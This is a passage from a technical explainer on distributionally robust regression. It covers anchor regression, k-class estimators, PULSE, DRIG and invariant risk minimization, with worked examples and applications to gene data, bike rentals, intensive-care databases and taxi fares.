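Anchor stability implies that the coefficients are causal effects and that no hidden variable confounds the predictors and the target, provided four further conditions hold: the model has no feedback loops, no effects cancel exactly, some anchor affects each predictor directly, and some choice of coefficients leaves no error that the anchors can explain. The analyst doesn't have to know beforehand whether the anchor is a valid instrument.

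In the worked example, the two coefficients are 2 and 1, so anchor stability fails, as expected with a hidden confounder. The new appliance in the household example shows why the conditions are necessary. The slope is 3.5 for every γ even though H confounds X and Y. The conditions do not hold in this case, because the appliance does not affect the thermostat and no slope removes the appliance's effect from the residual.

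### Rare shifts

C_γ depends on the average squared size of the training shifts, so it may leave out a large shift that occurred in only a few environments. Londschien gives an example with two predictors. In 90% of the data, the first predictor shifts by 1 in either direction. In the other 10%, the second predictor shifts by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for each predictor, so C_γ includes the rare shifts only if γ is at least 10. But with γ = 10 it also includes shifts of 3 in the first predictor, which never shifted by more than 1.

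Londschien's variant replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their average over the worst part of the data, such as the worst tenth. This tail average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance. If the tail is no larger than the smallest environment's share of the data, the variant's exact worst-case theorem covers every training shift, its reverse, and all weighted averages of these, each multiplied by √γ. In the example, a tail of one tenth with γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts.

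In Londschien's model, both predictors depend on hidden confounders that also affect the target. When we work out the coefficients for this example, ordinary anchor regression with γ = 10 gives both predictors a coefficient of 0.09, with an expected squared error of 3.68 in the common environments and 2.74 in the rare ones. The variant gives coefficients of 0.41 and 0.14, and the errors fall to 3.45 and 2.45. Ordinary anchor regression treats the predictors alike and shrinks both coefficients, whereas the variant can give the first more weight.

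The variant's advantage depends on how the shifts are distributed. If they have an elliptical distribution, such as the normal, the tail average is a fixed multiple of the ordinary average. The variant then amounts to anchor regression with a larger γ, and estimating the tail only makes the coefficients less precise.

### Quantiles of the error

The choice of γ can also be interpreted without a structural causal model. Suppose that X, Y and a single anchor A are jointly normal with mean zero. The expected squared error at a given value of the anchor, E[R² | A], is then the variance of the residual R given A plus the square of its mean given A. The variance is the same at every value of A, so it equals the first part of the loss. The squared mean varies with A.

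This conditional mean is itself normal, with mean zero and variance E[(P_A R)²]. Its square is therefore that variance multiplied by the square of a standard normal variable, which follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It follows that any given quantile of the error across anchor values is

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ·E[(P_A R)²],

with γ equal to the same quantile of the chi-squared distribution. Minimizing the anchor regression loss minimizes this quantile. The result extends to several anchors.

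| Quantile of the error | 50% | 68% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.45 | 1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.6 |

Least squares thus minimizes roughly the 68% quantile of the error across anchor values. Minimizing the median requires a γ below 1, which improves accuracy at typical anchor values but protects less against unusual ones.

If the anchor in the worked example is standard normal instead of ±1, its variance is still 1, so the coefficients stay the same. The 95% quantile of the error is 4.93 for least squares and 5 for the causal coefficient. Anchor regression with γ = 3.84 gives a coefficient of 1.34 and a quantile of 4.32, the lowest possible.

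For environment labels, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a similar result by treating the environments as random draws. They assume that the mean of (X, Y) in each environment comes from a common normal distribution, that the variation around the mean is the same everywhere, and that the loss weights environments equally. Each γ then corresponds to a quantile of the error in a new environment drawn in the same way. Unlike the worst-case theorem, this result gives the probability that the error exceeds a given level, but only if the new environment comes from the same distribution as the old ones. If the data are not normal, the correspondence between γ and the quantile is no longer exact.

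### K-class estimators

Econometricians had used the same formula for decades. In the late 1950s Henri Theil and A. L. Nagar studied k-class estimators, a family that contains least squares and two-stage least squares. When the anchors are not among the predictors, the estimator with parameter κ (kappa) between 0 and 1 minimizes

(1 − κ)·E[R²] + κ·E[(P_A R)²].

κ = 0 gives least squares and κ = 1 gives two-stage least squares. Since the anchor regression loss equals E[R²] + (γ − 1)·E[(P_A R)²], dividing it by γ gives the k-class formula with κ = (γ − 1)/γ. γ = 5, for example, corresponds to κ = 0.8. Rothenhäusler and colleagues did not know of these estimators when they proposed their method, according to *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025). They credit Martin Emil Jakobsen with noticing the connection.

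Econometricians used the formula for a different purpose. They wanted to estimate causal coefficients and needed an alternative to two-stage least squares, which can be erratic in small samples or with weak instruments. They usually let κ approach 1 as the sample grows, so that the estimate converges to the causal coefficient. Some versions, such as limited-information maximum likelihood and Fuller's estimators, compute κ from the data. Anchor regression keeps γ fixed, so its coefficients generally do not converge to the causal ones, even if the anchor is a valid instrument.

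Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, show that for any fixed κ from 0 up to but not including 1, the k-class estimator converges to the coefficients with the lowest worst-case risk over shifts whose squared size is at most 1/(1 − κ) times the training average. This factor is γ, so the result matches the anchor regression theorem. Jakobsen and Peters also extend it to formulas that include some of the anchors as predictors. The guarantee holds even if there are too few anchors to identify the causal coefficients, or if the anchors affect the target directly. It does not apply when the analyst computes κ from the data, as in Fuller's estimators.

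*Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation* (2024) uses the connection in the other direction, to explain why k-class estimators perform better with weak instruments. Two-stage least squares corresponds to protection against unbounded shifts. This protection relies on the variation in the predictors that the instrument explains, which is small when the instrument is weak. A κ below 1 keeps some weight on the ordinary squared error, which uses all the variation in the data.

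### The PULSE estimator

Jakobsen and Peters also propose a way to set κ from the data when the aim is to estimate causal coefficients. Their p-uncorrelated least squares estimator, or PULSE, considers all coefficients for which a test does not reject the hypothesis that the residual is uncorrelated with the anchors. Among these, it picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the data. With n observations and q anchors, the test compares

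n × (mean square of P_A R) / (mean square of R)

with a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom.

If least squares passes the test, PULSE returns least squares. Otherwise it raises γ until the coefficients just pass. Jakobsen and Peters prove that this search finds the best of all acceptable coefficients, even though the acceptable set may not be convex. If no coefficients pass, the procedure warns that an assumption may be wrong.

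In the worked example, assume that sample averages equal their expected values and that the test has level 5%. In samples of up to 31 observations, least squares passes the test, so PULSE uses γ = 1. With 200 observations, it uses a γ of about 5 and returns a coefficient of 1.28. With 20,000 observations, γ is about 63 and the coefficient is 1.03. PULSE moves from the least-squares coefficient towards the causal coefficient as the sample becomes large enough to distinguish them. It converges to the causal coefficient if the anchors are valid instruments and there are enough of them.

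In simulations by Jakobsen and Peters, PULSE varied less from sample to sample than two-stage least squares, and in several settings with weak instruments it had a smaller mean squared error than both two-stage least squares and Fuller's estimators. PULSE chooses γ to suit the sample size, so the γ it returns is not an estimate of how large future shifts will be. An analyst who wants protection against shifts of a particular size has to choose γ another way.

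## What anchor regression assumes and how it has performed

The anchor regression loss equals a worst-case risk only within the theorem's model, where all equations are linear and no other variable affects the anchor. The model also assumes that future data differ from the training data only through shifts in directions that the anchor has already produced. Real data rarely satisfy all of these assumptions, and some violations do more harm than others.

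### Curved relations

Suppose X = A + N_X and Y = X² + N_Y, where the anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Y tends to rise with X in the environment where A = 1 and fall where A = −1, and the two slopes cancel in the pooled data. The mean of Y is 2 in both environments, so the anchor explains none of the variation in Y. Anchor regression therefore gives X a coefficient of zero for every γ and always predicts 2.

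Its loss is 7 for every γ. If the theorem applied, the expected squared error would stay at 7 under shifts of any size, but in a new environment with X = t + N_X, the error is t⁴ + 2t² + 4, which is 103 at t = 3. Including X² as a predictor would bring the error down to 1 for every t, but the method does not detect that this term is missing. The analyst would have to notice that the slopes differ between environments.

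Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest a nonlinear version that replaces b·X in the loss with a flexible function of X. They expect it to behave much like the linear method, but they can't describe the shifts it guards against as simply.

### Anchors that depend on the target

An anchor that the target affects can make predictions less robust. Suppose X = N_X, Y = X + N_Y and A = Y + N_A, again with standard normal noise. There is no hidden confounder, and least squares gives the causal coefficient of 1. But A contains N_Y, the part of the target that no formula in X can predict, so the residual is always correlated with the anchor. Anchor regression tries to reduce this correlation by overstating the effect of X. Its coefficient is

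b = (2γ + 1)/(γ + 2),

which rises from 1 at γ = 1 towards 2. If X later shifts by t, the coefficient of 1 still has an error of 1, while a coefficient of 2 has an error of 2 + t². A larger γ therefore increases the damage that shifts can do.

Variables whose values were fixed before the target's, such as the hospital or the year of admission, avoid this problem, but a diagnosis code that doctors assign at discharge does not.

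### Changes in spread

The theorem doesn't cover a change in the electricity price, because a new price multiplies every bill instead of adding a fixed amount. It also doesn't cover an environment where the only change is that a variable's variance is higher than its average in training.

Suppose that, in the earlier model where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the noise in X₂ has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, with half the data from each. Every variable has the same mean in both environments, so the anchor explains none of their variance, and anchor regression gives the pooled least-squares weights for every γ, which are 5/7 on X₁ and 2/7 on X₂. If the noise variance later rises to 10, this predictor's error is 1.33, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

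Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method that learns from such changes, called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It compares the whole expected squared error between environments, where anchor regression compares only the mean residual. If E₀ is the error in the environment where it is smallest and w_e are the weights of the environments, the DRIG loss is

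E₀ + γ·Σ w_e·(E_e − E₀).

With γ = 1, DRIG is pooled least squares. In the example, the errors in the two environments differ only through the noise in X₂, and the DRIG loss equals the expected error in an environment where that noise has variance 1 + 1.5γ. With γ = 6 the variance is 10, and the best weights, 10/11 on X₁ and 1/11 on X₂, reduce the error in that environment to 0.91. As γ grows, the weight on X₂ goes to zero and the predictor approaches the causal one.

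If the environments differ only in their means, DRIG is identical to anchor regression. If variances change too, Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG protects against shifts in strictly more directions than anchor regression does. DRIG needs a reference environment in which the disturbances are weaker than in all the others, such as data collected before any intervention, although they show how to relax this condition. It still assumes that the equations are linear, with the same coefficients in every environment.

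### Directions absent from the training data

Raising γ does not help against shifts in new directions. Suppose

X₁ = A + N₁;  X₂ = H + N₂;  Y = X₁ + X₂ + 2H + N_Y,

where H is hidden. The anchor moves X₁ but not X₂. For every γ, anchor regression gives X₁ its causal coefficient of 1 and X₂ a coefficient of 2, because it credits X₂ with part of the effect of H. If something later shifts X₂ by s, the error rises from 3 to 3 + s².

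A coefficient of 1 on X₂ would have a constant error of 5, but the training data cannot reveal that 1 is the right value. Nothing in the data moved X₂ independently of the confounder, so a model in which X₂ has some other effect a, with confounding of a different strength, fits equally well. If the true effect is a, a coefficient b on X₂ has the error

s²(a − b)² + 2(b − 2)² + 3.

The data determine the last two terms but not a, so they only restrict the worst-case risk to a range of values. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study this situation in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. They look for the predictor that minimizes the worst-case risk over all shifts and all models that fit the training data. This worst-case risk is finite only if the analyst supplies a limit on the size of the causal effects.

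In the example, suppose that background knowledge places a between −2 and 2. The table gives the largest error over all such values.

| Coefficient on X₂ | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (anchor regression, any γ) | 3 | 19 | 67 |
| 2/3 | 6.6 | 13.7 | 35 |
| 0 | 11 | 15 | 27 |

For a shift of 1, the best coefficient is 2/3. Once the shift exceeds about 1.4, it is best to ignore X₂. Kostin and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their linear model. If large shifts may occur in new directions, the optimal predictor does not use the covariates' variation in those directions, though it uses some of that variation when the shifts are smaller. Anchor regression is close to optimal only if the unseen shifts are very small. If all future shifts are in new directions, its worst-case error grows at the same rate as that of least squares.

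The methods were also tested on measurements of 622 genes in single cells. Each of 28 genes served as the target, with the three genes most correlated with it as predictors. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which one predictor gene had been knocked out. When the test cells had the same knockout, anchor regression and DRIG predicted best. As the share of test cells with a different knockout grew, both fell further behind the method that allows for unseen directions.

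That method requires the user to state which new directions are possible and how large the effects and shifts might be. Its model also excludes shifts in the target or in hidden confounders, which anchor regression allows.

### Choosing γ

If the linear model holds, γ is the squared ratio of future to past shifts, so an analyst who expects shifts twice as large as those in the training data would choose γ = 4. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against choosing γ from the chi-squared distribution, because real data are rarely normally distributed.

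They recommend cross-validation, with one change from the usual procedure:

1. Choose the quantile of the error to minimize, such as the 90% quantile across days or hospitals.
2. Split the data so that each level of the anchor, such as a day, is either entirely in the training part or entirely in the test part.
3. Fit the coefficients for a range of values of γ on the training part, and compute the chosen quantile of the error across the levels in the test part.
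4. Repeat with other splits, average the results, and choose the γ with the smallest average.

The second step, holding out whole days, tests how well a formula predicts for days it has not seen. An ordinary random split would put some hours of every day in both parts. The test data would then contain no new shifts, and the procedure would tend to select γ near 1, since least squares is best when nothing changes.

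Choosing γ by holding out training environments assumes that future environments will differ from the training environments about as much as these differ from one another. If they differ more, the selected γ is too small. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, holding out one hospital database at a time typically led to a γ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for databases similar to the training data but too small for the most dissimilar ones. Choosing γ by the worst held-out database instead of the average also has a drawback, because the worst error may come from a hospital whose patients are simply harder to predict.

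Ordinary regularization, which shrinks coefficients to prevent overfitting, further complicates the choice of γ. In the same study, increasing this shrinkage tenfold reduced the best γ for the linear model by a factor of about ten, so an analyst can't set γ from the expected size of the shifts alone. The researchers know of no explanation for this effect.

Small environments also limit the effect of γ. With few observations, an environment's mean residual differs from zero by chance, and its square overstates the true squared mean, on average, by the residual variance divided by the number of observations. Londschien notes that when every environment has n observations, the effective γ therefore cannot exceed n. With 20 observations per environment, a nominal γ of 20 acts like a γ of about 10.

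A theorem by Rothenhäusler and colleagues for the lasso version likewise depends on the smallest group. With d predictors, of which s have nonzero coefficients, and q environments, the estimated formula's worst-case risk exceeds the minimum by an amount of order

s·(log d + log q)/n_min,

where n_min is the number of observations in the smallest environment. The result requires normal noise and predictors that are not too strongly related. The number of predictors enters only through its logarithm, so thousands of predictors may be manageable, but a single hospital with a handful of patients weakens the bound.

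### What anchor stability implies

Anchor stability means that the coefficients at γ = 0 and γ → ∞ agree, in which case the choice of γ doesn't matter. If some choice of coefficients also leaves errors uncorrelated with the anchors, the prediction error stays the same under shifts of any size in the directions that the anchors cover, and a new regression on data with such shifts would return the same coefficients.

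The causal interpretation needs the further conditions described earlier. Under anchor stability, the residual is uncorrelated with both the predictors X and the anchor, so once we know X, the anchor provides no further linear information about Y. If a hidden variable H affected both X and Y, then among cases with the same X, a high value of the anchor would tend to go with a low value of H, because both contribute to X. The anchor would then provide information about H, and so about Y. Since it provides none, there is no such H, unless two effects cancel exactly.

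Such a cancellation occurs when X = A + H + N_X and Y = X + 2H + A + N_Y. The anchor's direct effect on Y raises the coefficient for γ → ∞ from 1 to 2, and confounding by H raises the coefficient for γ = 0 by the same amount. The coefficient is therefore 2 for every γ, although the causal effect of X is 1. As long as the anchor continues to move X and Y together, the mean squared error of the predictions stays at 3, however far it moves them. If something else moves X by t and affects Y only through X, the error is 3 + t².

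Exact cancellations should be rare, but agreement within sampling error is common. A weak anchor makes the coefficients for large γ imprecise, so failing to find a difference is then poor evidence that there is none. Rothenhäusler and colleagues see anchor stability as most useful for screening many possible effects when nobody knows whether the anchor is an instrument or a confounder. The coefficient for γ → ∞ would be the right one if the anchor were an instrument, but one would normally adjust for an observed confounder, which corresponds to γ = 0. If the two coefficients are the same, the analyst doesn't have to choose between them.

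### Gene associations in 13 tissues

The original paper applied a weak form of anchor stability to gene activity in human tissue, to test whether the strongest associations between genes in one tissue would reappear in another. The data came from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project and included 12,948 genes and 11,688 samples, taken after death from 714 donors. Rothenhäusler and colleagues used the 13 tissues with more than 300 samples.

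For a given target gene, they ranked all other genes in two ways. The first ranking used lasso coefficients after removing the effects of the anchors, which corresponds to γ = 0. The second used the smallest absolute value of each gene's coefficient across all γ between 0 and 1, so a gene ranked highly only if its coefficient stayed away from zero throughout. The anchors were sex, the genotyping platform, measures of genetic ancestry and estimates of hidden sources of variation. Tissue could not serve as an anchor because the data had been normalized so that each gene had the same average in every tissue.

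They then counted how many of the top genes (up to 20) in one tissue were also among the top genes in another, and averaged the counts over 200 randomly chosen targets. Ranking by stability gave more overlap than the lasso, and both did better than chance.

This is evidence that the rankings replicate, but not that they are causal or predict well. A lasso formula explained 37% of the variance on average in new samples from the same tissue, but in a different tissue it predicted slightly worse than a constant. Staying away from zero between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is a much weaker condition on a coefficient than the agreement the causal theorem requires. The estimates of hidden variation come partly from the gene data, so they aren't strictly valid anchors.

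### Bike rentals

The paper's second application predicts hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The data cover 17,379 hours in 2011 and 2012. The anchor is the date, so each day is an environment, and demand on some days differs greatly from what the weather suggests. Rothenhäusler and colleagues divided the period into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block after training on the other four. They judged a formula by the quantiles of its daily average squared error.

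As expected, larger values of γ reduced the error on the worst days and slightly increased it on the best days. For the 90% quantile, the best γ was about 2, compared with the 2.7 recommended by the theory for normal data, and the error was about 10% lower than with least squares. For the 5% quantile, the best γ was about 0.35, while the theoretical value was 0.004. This gap illustrates why they prefer cross-validation to the formula. The 10% improvement is somewhat optimistic because they picked the best γ using the same blocks on which they measured the error.

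### Intensive care in nine databases

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, by Malte Londschien, Manuel Burger, Gunnar Rätsch and Peter Bühlmann, reports a much larger test. It uses about 10 million observations of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. One database covers 207 American hospitals, while several others each cover a single hospital.

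The researchers predicted four outcomes from 100 to 200 features of a patient's recent history:

- whether circulatory failure would begin within 8 hours;
- whether acute kidney injury would begin within 48 hours;
- the logarithm of blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation, 4 hours ahead;
- the logarithm of blood creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead.

They used the database label as the anchor. They treated six databases as the core and made predictions for each with a model trained on the other five. They expected the remaining three to be the most dissimilar and used them only for testing. These came from a Chinese children's hospital, a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections, and a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records.

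The study also introduced an implementation of anchor boosting. Gradient boosting builds a prediction from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous trees. In anchor boosting, the next tree is fitted to each case's residual plus γ − 1 times the mean residual of that case's environment. If the current predictions for a hospital are too low on average, the added term raises the target for all of its cases. The method then sets the value at the end of each branch to minimize the anchor loss exactly. Anchor boosting has no worst-case theorem like the one for linear anchor regression. But trees offer a practical safeguard, because their predictions stay constant outside the range of the training data, while those of a linear formula continue to rise or fall.

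With a well-chosen γ, the percentage gains over γ = 1 were small. For creatinine, boosting reduced the mean squared error by about 1% on four databases and about 3% on the children's hospital database. The linear method reduced it by 1% to 3% on three databases. For kidney injury, boosting improved the area under the precision–recall curve, a standard measure for rare events, by about 1% on some databases and 4% on the children's hospital database. For lactate and circulatory failure, the methods helped on only some databases, often the dissimilar ones.

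To judge whether such gains matter, the researchers asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. For creatinine, the best γ roughly doubled this number on one database with boosting and on three with the linear method. A gain of 1% or less can therefore be equivalent to doubling the local data. The gain at the children's hospital is less impressive by this measure, because fewer than 100 of its own patients were enough to match even the improved models.

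Errors differed far more between databases than between values of γ. Some patient groups are harder to predict than others, so the hospital with the largest error isn't necessarily the one with the largest shift. The theorem's bound assumes average noise, so it may not hold for a particular hospital.

The choice of anchor mattered less than the theory suggests. For lactate, the researchers also tried patient identifiers, diagnosis codes, and the database label combined with details such as the ward, insurance and year. With each of these, some γ above 1 improved the linear method's predictions on three of the nine databases. The result for diagnosis codes is surprising because hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay, after the outcomes the model is meant to predict. In the earlier example, an anchor that depended on the target made predictions worse. Evidently this does not always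 happen in practice, but nobody has shown when such an anchor is safe to use.

### When local data are enough

A hospital with some data of its own can adapt an external model. For the linear version, the researchers refitted the coefficients on local patients with a penalty for moving far from the external values. For boosting, they kept the structure of the trees and replaced the predicted values with a mixture of the old values and new local estimates.

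The best approach depended on the number of local patients. With very few, it was best to use the external model unchanged, and with more, to refit it. With enough local patients, a model trained only on them was best, and neither the external data nor the anchor penalty added anything.

For five of the core databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database, and stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For predicting lactate or creatinine at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. The anchor penalty is therefore most relevant to a hospital that has few records but resembles the training hospitals closely enough for their data to help.

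### Other outcomes

A yes-or-no outcome such as kidney injury has no natural residual of the form Y − b·X. In 2022, Lucas Kook, Beate Sick and Peter Bühlmann proposed distributional anchor regression, which uses score residuals instead. A score residual measures how much the likelihood of the observed outcome would increase if the model's prediction were slightly higher. It is large and positive when an event occurs to which the model gave a low probability, and close to zero when the model gave the actual outcome a probability near one. The anchor penalty applies to the average score residual in each environment. The method also covers ordered outcomes, such as grades of severity, and censored ones, such as survival times known only to exceed the length of the study. The intensive-care study used score residuals for its two yes-or-no outcomes.

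Anchor regression can be applied to several numerical targets by adding up their anchor losses. Without further restrictions, this gives the same coefficients as a separate regression for each target. A joint method therefore helps only if it links the targets, for instance by predicting them all from a few shared combinations of the predictors. Durand and colleagues extended anchor regression to several targets in 2025.

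### Rare shifts in taxi fares

Londschien's variant for rare shifts penalizes the largest mean residuals, whereas methods that minimize the total error in the worst environments also give weight to environments that are merely noisy. In one simulation with a noisy environment and a strongly shifted one, this weighting made a method based on total error do worse than ordinary anchor regression.

Londschien tested the variant on New York taxi trips. The models predicted the logarithm of the amount paid from the distance, duration and time of a trip and a few other details, with the pickup zone as the anchor. Londschien trained them on about 6 million trips from July 2019 and tested them on about 200,000 from April 2020, during the pandemic. At a similar average error, the variant had a lower error than ordinary anchor regression in the worst tenth of zones. This was true of a linear model,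 boosted trees and a small neural network, although the worst-case theorem covers only the linear model.

The variant of anchor regression that concentrates on the worst environments estimates its penalty from less data. In simulations of three settings where it should help, it helped reliably once there were about 1,000 observations. With smaller samples, it could do worse than ordinary anchor regression in one of the settings.

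## From choosing variables to learning features: invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression need a list of meaningful variables, such as thermostat settings or gene activities. A photograph provides only pixels, and no pixel has a fixed meaning, because a cow's head covers different pixels if the cow moves slightly. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue that causation happens between the objects in front of the camera, not between pixels.

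A person who labels photographs looks at the pixels, so the image as a whole can be considered a cause of the label. The parents of the label are then all the pixels together, and naming them does not separate the animal from the background. Searching every subset of pixels would also be impossible, because even a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has about 10²³⁶ of them. Text has the same problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

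Yet some relations in images change between environments. Suppose most training photographs show cows on green pastures and camels in deserts. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard training method, minimizes the average error on the pooled data. It may produce a network that classifies every green landscape as a cow and fails to recognize cows at the beach. The background is a spurious feature because its relation to the target changes between environments. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the relation between cows and grass is not stable.

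Researchers often destroy this evidence by shuffling their data. The original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. MNIST, the standard version, mixes the writers so that the training and test sets are alike.

### One final predictor for all environments

A representation is a set of features computed from raw inputs, usually by a neural network, on which the final prediction is based. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) searches over representations instead of subsets of variables. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final predictor w, which turns the features into a prediction. With R_e for the risk in environment e, the problem is to

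minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the condition that, in every training environment, no other final predictor based on Φ has a lower risk than w.

If Φ includes the background, the best w gives it more weight in the country where 90% of cows stand on grass, so no single w is optimal in both countries. A Φ that represents only the animal's shape can satisfy the condition.

Under squared error, the best prediction from a set of features is the mean of Y conditional on those features. The condition therefore holds exactly when this conditional mean is the same in every environment, at all feature values the environments share.

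Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with the model used earlier, X₁ = N₁, Y = X₁ + N_Y and X₂ = Y + N₂. N₂ has variance 1, while N₁ and N_Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

| Features | Best weights at variance 10 | Best weights at variance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only X₁ has the same best weight in both environments. Least squares on equal amounts of data from each gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16, so it relies almost entirely on the effect X₂. Minimizing the larger of the two training errors gives weights of 1/21 and 20/21, which rely on X₂ even more. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, minimizing the worst training error amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the training errors.

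The invariant rule's average training error here is 15, compared with 0.94 for least squares. In the first environment, it does better than least squares only if the noise variance of X₂ rises from 1 to more than about 11.

### What IRM keeps from invariant causal prediction

Like invariant causal prediction, IRM needs data with environment labels and relies on the unwanted relations differing between environments while the wanted one stays the same. But it drops most of the statistical procedure that invariant causal prediction uses.

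| | Invariant causal prediction | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Subsets of the measured variables | Functions of the raw input |
| What must match across environments | Distribution of Y given the subset | Optimal final predictor |
| Choice among qualifying candidates | Variables common to all accepted subsets | Lowest training error |
| Output | A set of causes with confidence intervals | A single predictor |
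| Control of errors in finite samples | Limits the chance of naming a false cause | None in the 2019 paper |

IRM's weaker matching condition can be an advantage in regression. In the example, the spread of Y around X₁ doubles from one environment to the other, so with enough data invariant causal prediction rejects {X₁} and every other set, and reports no causes. IRM accepts X₁ because the conditional mean is unchanged. For classification with the usual cross-entropy loss, the two conditions are the same. Lopez-Paz (2026) notes in *Against All Likelihood* that in this case, if the final predictor can be any function, IRM requires Y to be independent of the environment given Φ(X). This is the definition of an invariant set, applied to learned features instead of measured variables.

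The two methods also behave differently on uninformative data. If only the variance of X₁ differs between environments, invariant causal prediction selects only X₁, while IRM returns (X₁ + X₂)/2 because it has lower training error. If the environments do not differ at all, invariant causal prediction returns an empty set, which warns the user, while IRM returns the same predictor as ERM with no warning.

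### Deriving the practical penalty

The IRM problem has two levels, because checking a single representation requires finding the best final predictor in each environment. A neural network's representation changes at every training step, so this search would have to be repeated each time. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a penalty that takes little computation, which they derive for squared error and a linear w.

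An obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and the least-squares weights in each environment. To see why it fails, take the features (X₁, cX₂) and w = (1, 0), so that c controls how much of the spurious feature the representation contains. At variance 10, the penalty is

0.83·(1 + 1/c²)

for any nonzero c, and zero at c = 0. As c shrinks, least squares compensates with an ever larger weight on cX₂, so the penalty grows without limit just before the right answer. Training by small steps would move away from it.

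The least-squares weights solve the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY]. Penalizing the squared difference between the two sides avoids inverting E[ΦΦᵀ], the step that caused the problem. In the example, this penalty is 100c², which falls smoothly to zero as c approaches 0.

Multiplying the features by a small number k and dividing w by k leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the penalty by k². A network could therefore still bring the penalty close to zero without becoming any more invariant. Fixing w prevents this. It loses no generality in the linear case, because Φ can absorb any rescaling or rotation of the features. Φ can even output a single number, the prediction itself, with w set to 1.

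For squared error, the remaining penalty is, up to a constant factor, the square of the derivative of the risk with respect to w. The derivative also makes sense for other losses, which gives the practical method, IRMv1:

minimize Σ { R_e(Φ) + λ·[d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1]² } over Φ.

The parameter λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM. The derivative is zero if rescaling the predictions in an environment cannot reduce the error there. For squared error, the derivative equals −2·E_e[(Y − Φ)Φ], so when the means are zero, it is zero only if the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the predictions.

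We can check the penalty on the example by setting Φ = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂. If the variance of N₁ and N_Y is σ², the derivative is zero when

σ²·(a₁ + 2a₂ − a₁² − 2a₁a₂ − 2a₂²) = a₂².

This can hold for two different values of σ² only if a₂ = 0 and a₁ is 0 or 1. The penalty therefore leaves only the causal predictor and the constant prediction of zero, and the causal predictor has the lower training error.

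Anchor regression would not have found this answer, because every variable has mean zero in both environments. IRMv1 penalizes the mean of the residual times the prediction, which also responds to changes in variance.

When networks are trained on small random batches, the square of a noisy derivative is too large on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the derivatives from two separate batches. The objective can still have several local minima, so the result may depend on where training starts. Fixing w at a single number also weakens the condition, because a prediction may pass the rescaling test even though a nonlinear correction would improve it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) later showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this weakening can matter.

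### The linear guarantee

The 2019 paper proves one theorem about generalization to new environments, for a linear model in which nobody observes the causal features separately:

Y = β·Z₁ + ε;  X = S·(Z₁, Z₂).

Z₁ contains the features with a stable relation to the target, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. Z₂ contains everything else and may be related to Z₁ and ε in any way. The analyst sees only X, in which an unknown matrix S has mixed Z₁ and Z₂, but it must be possible to recover Z₁ from X with a linear function. The model need not come from a causal graph, and the data need not be normally distributed.

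Suppose X has d components and the representation is a matrix Φ of rank r, so that it keeps r independent combinations of them. The training environments must satisfy a condition called linear general position. There must be more than d − r + d/r environments, and for every nonzero vector x, the vectors

q_e = E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε]

must together span more than d − r dimensions. The theorem states that if a single w is then optimal for Φ in every training environment, the resulting predictor is β·Z₁ and is invariant in all environments of the model.

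For the proof, let x be the difference between the learned coefficients on X and the correct ones. The normal equations in environment e reduce to Φq_e = 0, so every q_e lies in the null space of Φ, which has dimension d − r. If x were not zero, the q_e would span more than d − r dimensions, which is impossible.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that, with enough environments, the condition fails only for exceptional choices of the matrices E_e[XXᵀ]. But real environments may differ in only one or two respects, which can make their matrices exceptional. The two-predictor example violates the condition however many values of σ² one adds. The combination 2X₁ − X₂ is uncorrelated with Y at every σ², so its optimal weight is zero in every environment. The constraint therefore allows this useless predictor, but minimizing the training error rules it out, so the method can succeed where the theorem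 does not apply.

The theorem also requires many environments: more than 12 for 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10. Arjovsky and colleagues used only three in their simulations with 20 inputs, and IRMv1 still estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups. Invariant causal prediction had large errors on the causal weights because it rejected most variables. But only one of the eight set-ups met its assumptions. The others mixed the variables, added a hidden confounder or changed the noise in Y.

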